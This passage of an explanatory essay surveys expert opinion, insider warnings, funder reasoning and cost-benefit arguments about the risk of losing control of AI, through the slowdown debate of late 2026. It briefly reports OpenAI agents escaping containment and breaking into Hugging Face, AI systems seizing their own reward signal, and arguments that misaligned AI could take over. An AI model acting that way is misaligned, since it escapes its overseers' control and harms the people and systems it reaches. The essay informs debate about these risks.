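Respondents chose which topics to answer, and the percentages suggest that only about 160 people answered most of the questions on ethics and safety. AAAI published no figure for loss of control, so it is unclear how many respondents worried about it. Respondents could also oppose a halt and still take the risk seriously. Of those who answered, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The answers predate the rapid progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds about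 how far current methods can go.

### Agreement on research and on evidence

In April 2025 Singapore's government hosted more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. All three apply to malfunctions, since a developer can look for a fault in advance, try to design it out, or notice it in use and step in. The participants looked for areas where even rival companies and countries would benefit from sharing research. They did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and the document does not settle the question.

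The successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), has a separate section on assessing the risk of losing control, which shows that the participants consider this risk a proper subject for research. As with the 2015 letter, they may still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how large the risk is.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations. It divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability, such as faulty code or false medical advice, and loss of control.

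This format leaves more room for disagreement than a joint declaration does. The first edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still records wide disagreement about the likelihood, along with the judgement that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement dates from February, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

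Such a summary gives little idea of how many experts hold each position. A reader can't tell whether the three camps are equal in size or one is much larger than the other two. The Expert Survey is more useful for that, despite its problems with wording.

### One sentence about extinction

The best-known public warning is a 22-word sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

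Many people could agree with the sentence because it is so short, but it leaves out nearly everything that divides them, including how likely extinction is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 0.1%, since even that would be an alarming chance of everyone dying. The sentence also does not distinguish accidents from misuse.

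Other letters made clearer demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 32,000 people signed. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, but anyone can sign, so the total mostly shows how widely it spread. Signature counts also don't measure how many people disagree.

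Some prominent researchers rejected the one-sentence 2023 statement. LeCun replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet, and that it was too early to discuss making it safe. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, named pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real threats and expected AI to help address them. LeCun's argument about timing is weaker now that AI systems prove major theorems and do a growing share of AI research.

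### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected responses from other insiders, many of whom agreed. Coxon later said that the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent frightened him more than current models did.

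Later that month, Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, released video testimonials from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The warnings are similar but differ in their predicted outcomes and timing.

| Who | Position | What they warned of | Time limit |
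|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto | 10% is a reasonable estimate for extinction | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | Co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | A "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" |
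| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Several ways AI could go badly, with no figure for extinction | None reported |

Christiano's statement, reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), is the closest of the five to this subject because it concerns losing control rather than every way that AI could kill people. But it contains no number, and "meaningful" could describe anything from 1% to 50%. Hubinger's estimate is the most precise, but it presumably covers deliberate attacks too.

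Christiano had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student. Alex Turner, who developed the theorems on power-seeking and left Google DeepMind in June 2026, also supported Coxon. Some of these warnings came from people who had worked on the problem for years.

Journalists and campaigners sought out these people because of their concerns. Zeteo lists nine, and Palisade chose whom to film, so neither collection shows what proportion of their colleagues agree. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the concern common among her peers, but they are unlikely to be a random sample of the company. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter from July, gives a firmer lower limit on the number of employees who are concerned. Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that it had more than 1,300 signatures by October. But the letter asked the US government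 to support tools for slowing automated AI development, which someone could want without expecting extinction.

### Doubts about the numbers and the motives

LeCun again rejected the warnings. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as calling AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and any estimate of its probability a wild guess. Many people consider the danger of nuclear war quite large, so his comparison does not show that the danger from AI is small. Hinton has put the probability higher, at 10% to 20%, but he also calls such numbers wild guesses that come from "gut feeling".

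A second objection, which Weld made in 2017, is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already causing. The objection could be right even if the risk of extinction were real, because it concerns where people direct their attention. Most respondents to the AAAI questionnaire wanted the two communities to work together more closely, which suggests that many researchers would rather not choose between the two concerns.

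Other critics suspect that company leaders' warnings are marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Leaders might also welcome regulations that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Conitzer and Russell note this suspicion but wonder whether a company benefits from saying its technology could end humanity. Anthropic planned to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before selling its shares to the public. Such a warning would be odd advertising, but it is not strong evidence of sincerity, because companies routinely disclose risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

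The marketing explanation fits individual employees less well. Coxon gave up his job, and Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo's writers doubted that he and his colleagues would do so once they could sell the shares. Staff also have reasons to play down their fears. Coxon alleged that senior people choose milder words for the press, and in Palisade's videos employees complained that companies celebrate those who build new models more than those who urge caution. It is hard to know which pressure is stronger.

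Employees of AI companies are more reliable sources on what their companies have prepared than on the probability of extinction. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In October, researchers, executives and campaigners met in Berkeley at The Curve, an annual conference where most speakers could remain anonymous. An employee of one major company told Pariser that a rival's safety plan was basically the same as his own company's. Both covered the next 14 months, he said, and nobody had a reasonable plan after that. If he is wrong, a company could show it by publishing a plan that covers a longer period.

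## Why the risk is judged important, and why some disagree

A person can expect AI to turn out well and still rank an AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems. The ranking depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much further effort would reduce its probability. Most critics accept that extinction would be terrible, but they mostly argue that estimates of its probability are guesses, that nobody knows what efforts to reduce it achieve, or that the subject takes attention away from harm AI already does.

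### How one funder decided

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, published its reasoning in unusual detail. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (August 2015) was a brief first look at whether the subject deserved more work. Staff had talked for years with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does mathematical research on safe AI. They also consulted senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich, and attended the Puerto Rico conference. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and now the head of Anthropic, was one of their two main technical advisers.

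The investigators found Bostrom's argument highly speculative but plausible. The fate of many species depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent than other animals. That advantage evolved so quickly that it may be small in absolute terms, so a modest further step in intelligence might have very large effects. But the investigators also saw reasons for doubt. Narrow systems might transform the world before general ones existed, and a machine with a flawed goal might simply tamper with its own reward. Progress could also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

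Open Philanthropy concluded that it was better to prepare, because the risk was plausible, the stakes were very large, and the uncertainty was extreme. This makes sense if the high estimates of the risk deserve some weight. A funder who thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should act much as if it were the average, about 5%, even though the sceptics may well be right. If the two estimates were 0.001% and 0.1%, the funder would be just as uncertain, but the average would be only about 0.05%.

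Open Philanthropy also drew a doubtful conclusion from the 2015 open letter on AI research priorities. It saw reason for concern whether the signatories were worried about losing control of AI or had signed without thinking about the question, because in the second case experts were failing to examine a possible danger. Inattention among experts does suggest that few people were working on the problem, but it is not evidence that the problem is real.

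Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its title with the investigation, applied the organisation's three tests for choosing a cause. The first is *importance*. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years someone would develop *transformative AI*, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He expected the effects to be mostly good, and thought a globally catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, partly because people would take precautions. But he could think of nothing else as likely to change the world so much in that time, with such a wide gap between the best and worst outcomes.

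*Neglectedness* measures how little others are doing about a problem. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and researchers applied for nearly ten times that amount.

*Tractability*, whether the work can succeed, had been Karnofsky's biggest doubt, because research on a technology that might be a century away could easily be useless. He changed his mind partly because he had come to think the technology might arrive much sooner. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could already work on, such as how to stop a system from seizing control of its own reward signal. Even if particular projects failed, grants could train people who would be useful later.

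Karnofsky and his colleagues also sought out AI researchers they did not know well, especially possible critics. They asked for 35 conversations and had 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and seemed to find broad support among most of the researchers. This was weak evidence, because most of them had spent little time on the subject and a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk.

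Karnofsky ended with a list of reservations. Ten years later, some look weaker and others remain open.

| Reservation in 2016 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| The estimate of when transformative AI might arrive is highly debatable | Early dates look more plausible now that AI does part of AI companies' own research |
| The organisation's views may come from an echo chamber | The 2023 Expert Survey found that many other AI researchers share the concern |
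| AI companies may do all the useful work themselves | They do a good deal, but Anthropic's head of alignment science says it has no plan yet for superintelligence |
| Publicity may lead to premature regulation | The White House still relies mainly on companies to regulate themselves |
| Catastrophic accidents may be easy to prevent | Still unknown. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in July 2026, but the harm was limited |

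Coefficient Giving has not adopted a new official position. According to Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the 2016 work supersedes the 2015 investigation, but the organisation has no institutional view and its staff often disagree. The writings it recommends are more pessimistic than Karnofsky was in 2016. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra argued that misaligned AI would more likely than not take over if companies raced ahead with the most straightforward training methods. Carlsmith, also on the staff, raised his estimate of the risk that year. Cotra's conclusion is conditional, so it does not contradict Karnofsky's expectation that people would take precautions.

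### What a small reduction is worth

Even a slight reduction in the risk could be valuable. The median estimate in the Expert Survey is 5%. If the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, a research programme that cut the risk by a thousandth, from 5% to 4.995%, would lower each person's chance of dying in it by one in 20,000. Among 8.2 billion people, that would save 410,000 lives in expectation, which is an average over a large chance that the programme makes no difference and a tiny chance that it saves everyone.

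The programme saves an expected 17,000 lives among 340 million Americans. US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base such figures on how much people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand for small increases. For example, paying $500 to avoid a one-in-20,000 chance of death implies a value of $10 million a life. At that rate, the programme is worth $170 billion to Americans alone.

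The conclusion also holds at probabilities below 5%. The table shows the same calculation using the superforecasters' median from 2022 and the sceptics' final median from the 2023 debate.

| Risk before the programme | Expected lives saved worldwide | Expected American lives saved | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 410,000 | 17,000 | $170 billion |
| 0.38% | 31,000 | 1,300 | $13 billion |
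| 0.12% | 9,800 | 410 | $4.1 billion |

Even a sceptic who accepts the last row should support a programme that achieves this reduction for $1 billion. However, these figures are probably too high for unintended catastrophes, because the survey's 5% also covers deliberate attacks and disempowerment that people survive. The survey also set no time limit, so its 5% covers catastrophes as distant as 2200, which would kill nobody alive today.

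In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations are given no weight. They think this is a better basis for public policy than giving overwhelming weight to future people, which would require a government to demand extreme sacrifices from its present citizens. Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* cites their work to argue that one can be concerned about these risks without focusing on the distant future.

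In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of output each year if the spending removed the risk completely.

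Jones then builds a model in which spending may be less effective. Under most of the assumptions he tries, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of output a year, or around $300 billion in the United States. This again gives no weight to future generations. The model cannot show how effective real spending would be, and if the spending achieved almost nothing, the right amount would be close to zero.

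### What future generations add

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent everything humanity might still achieve. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten.

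Bostrom quantified this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. On the same assumptions, the programme that saves 410,000 present lives would also save an expected 500 billion future lives.

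In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that such figures ignore later dangers. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* adds only *f* × *v*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*, and cutting this century's risk by a thousandth, to 19.98%, raises that to 4.001*v*. The gain is the same whatever *r* is, so a higher estimate of the risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it.

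Longtermists can reply that the risk is unusually high now and will fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or so. The gain could then be enormous, but only if the risk falls to a very low level. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years (10 million centuries), humanity would need an average risk of less than about two in a million per century.

Very large stakes also lead to strange advice. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a vaccination campaign certain to save 9,000. Few people would choose the project, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from zero. The case based on the 8.2 billion people alive today largely avoids this problem, because the same project would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. That case is therefore easier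 to defend, and its figures are already large enough to make the risk a priority if spending can reduce it.

### What the spending achieves

Cost-benefit analysis usually starts from measured risks, such as the number of deaths on a dangerous road before and after engineers add a barrier. For AI, the 5% is a median of opinions, and the reduction by one thousandth was an assumption. The result is proportional to both, so if the true reduction were one millionth, the $170 billion would fall to $170 million.

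Efforts to reduce the risk could instead increase it. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that well-meaning people could easily do harm, for example by making AI researchers hostile to the subject. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension at Anthropic, which tries to set a safer example by being among the leaders but speeds up the whole field in doing so. Suppose a programme has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one thousandth and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls from 410,000 lives to 82,000. That is still large, but it would become an expected loss if the chance of success were below 50%.

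Uncertainty about what the work achieves seems a stronger objection than the complaint that the probability is a guess. Replacing 5% with 0.12% makes the benefit about 40 times smaller, but the work might have no benefit at all or do harm. This uncertainty is also a reason to prefer work whose results people can check, such as monitors tested on records of real incidents.

### Does the subject distract from present harms?

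In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Weld's objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Across three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

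The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that thinking about one danger crowds out the other. It remains unclear whether institutions can also attend to both. Participants only had to read a few headlines, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on two problems. Some work addresses both dangers. For instance, a test that catches an agent exceeding its instructions protects today's customers as well as anyone a more capable agent might harm.

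### How neglected the problem is in late 2026

The subject gets far more attention than it did in 2015. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also asked for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,140 US adults later that month, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers.

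Companies have begun to take cautious steps. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

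The effect on AI progress may be much smaller than six weeks, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. In his model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period.

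In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The second reason is partly personal, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, postponing it for a year would result in a million more deaths. By the earlier calculation, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced a 5% risk of extinction to below about 4.988%.

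Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. If it takes about a year, the United States might manage it within its lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, no country can slow down long enough without an agreement with its rivals.

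The US administration rejects a slowdown, chiefly because of its rivalry with China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump wants minimal regulation to preserve American dominance, and that he and his allies dismiss the AI companies' fears as overblown or self-serving. Trump also called people who ask for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

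The suspicion of self-interest has some support. New York legislator Alex Bores, an influential critic of the industry, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. But a company that opposes regulation may still be right when it warns of disaster.

The argument about China is more serious, because an American slowdown could increase the risk if China then took the lead and was less careful. However, winning the race gives little protection against an unintended catastrophe, because a system that its makers cannot control endangers them as well as their rivals. The argument also assumes that China would refuse any agreement, but Gold (2026) contrasts Trump, who wants to leave AI as it is, with even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

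The administration has taken some steps on safety. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only a start. The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In October Bessent criticised "alarmism" but accepted that more cooperation with China on safety was desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026).

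Other leaders have called on governments to do more, though these calls are not binding. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

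In 2015, an extra million dollars would have roughly doubled the budget of MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, so the leading companies can afford as much safety research as they choose to do. But a company that slows down alone still risks being overtaken by a rival. Donors can pay for research into how an agreement to slow down together might work, but only governments can enforce one.
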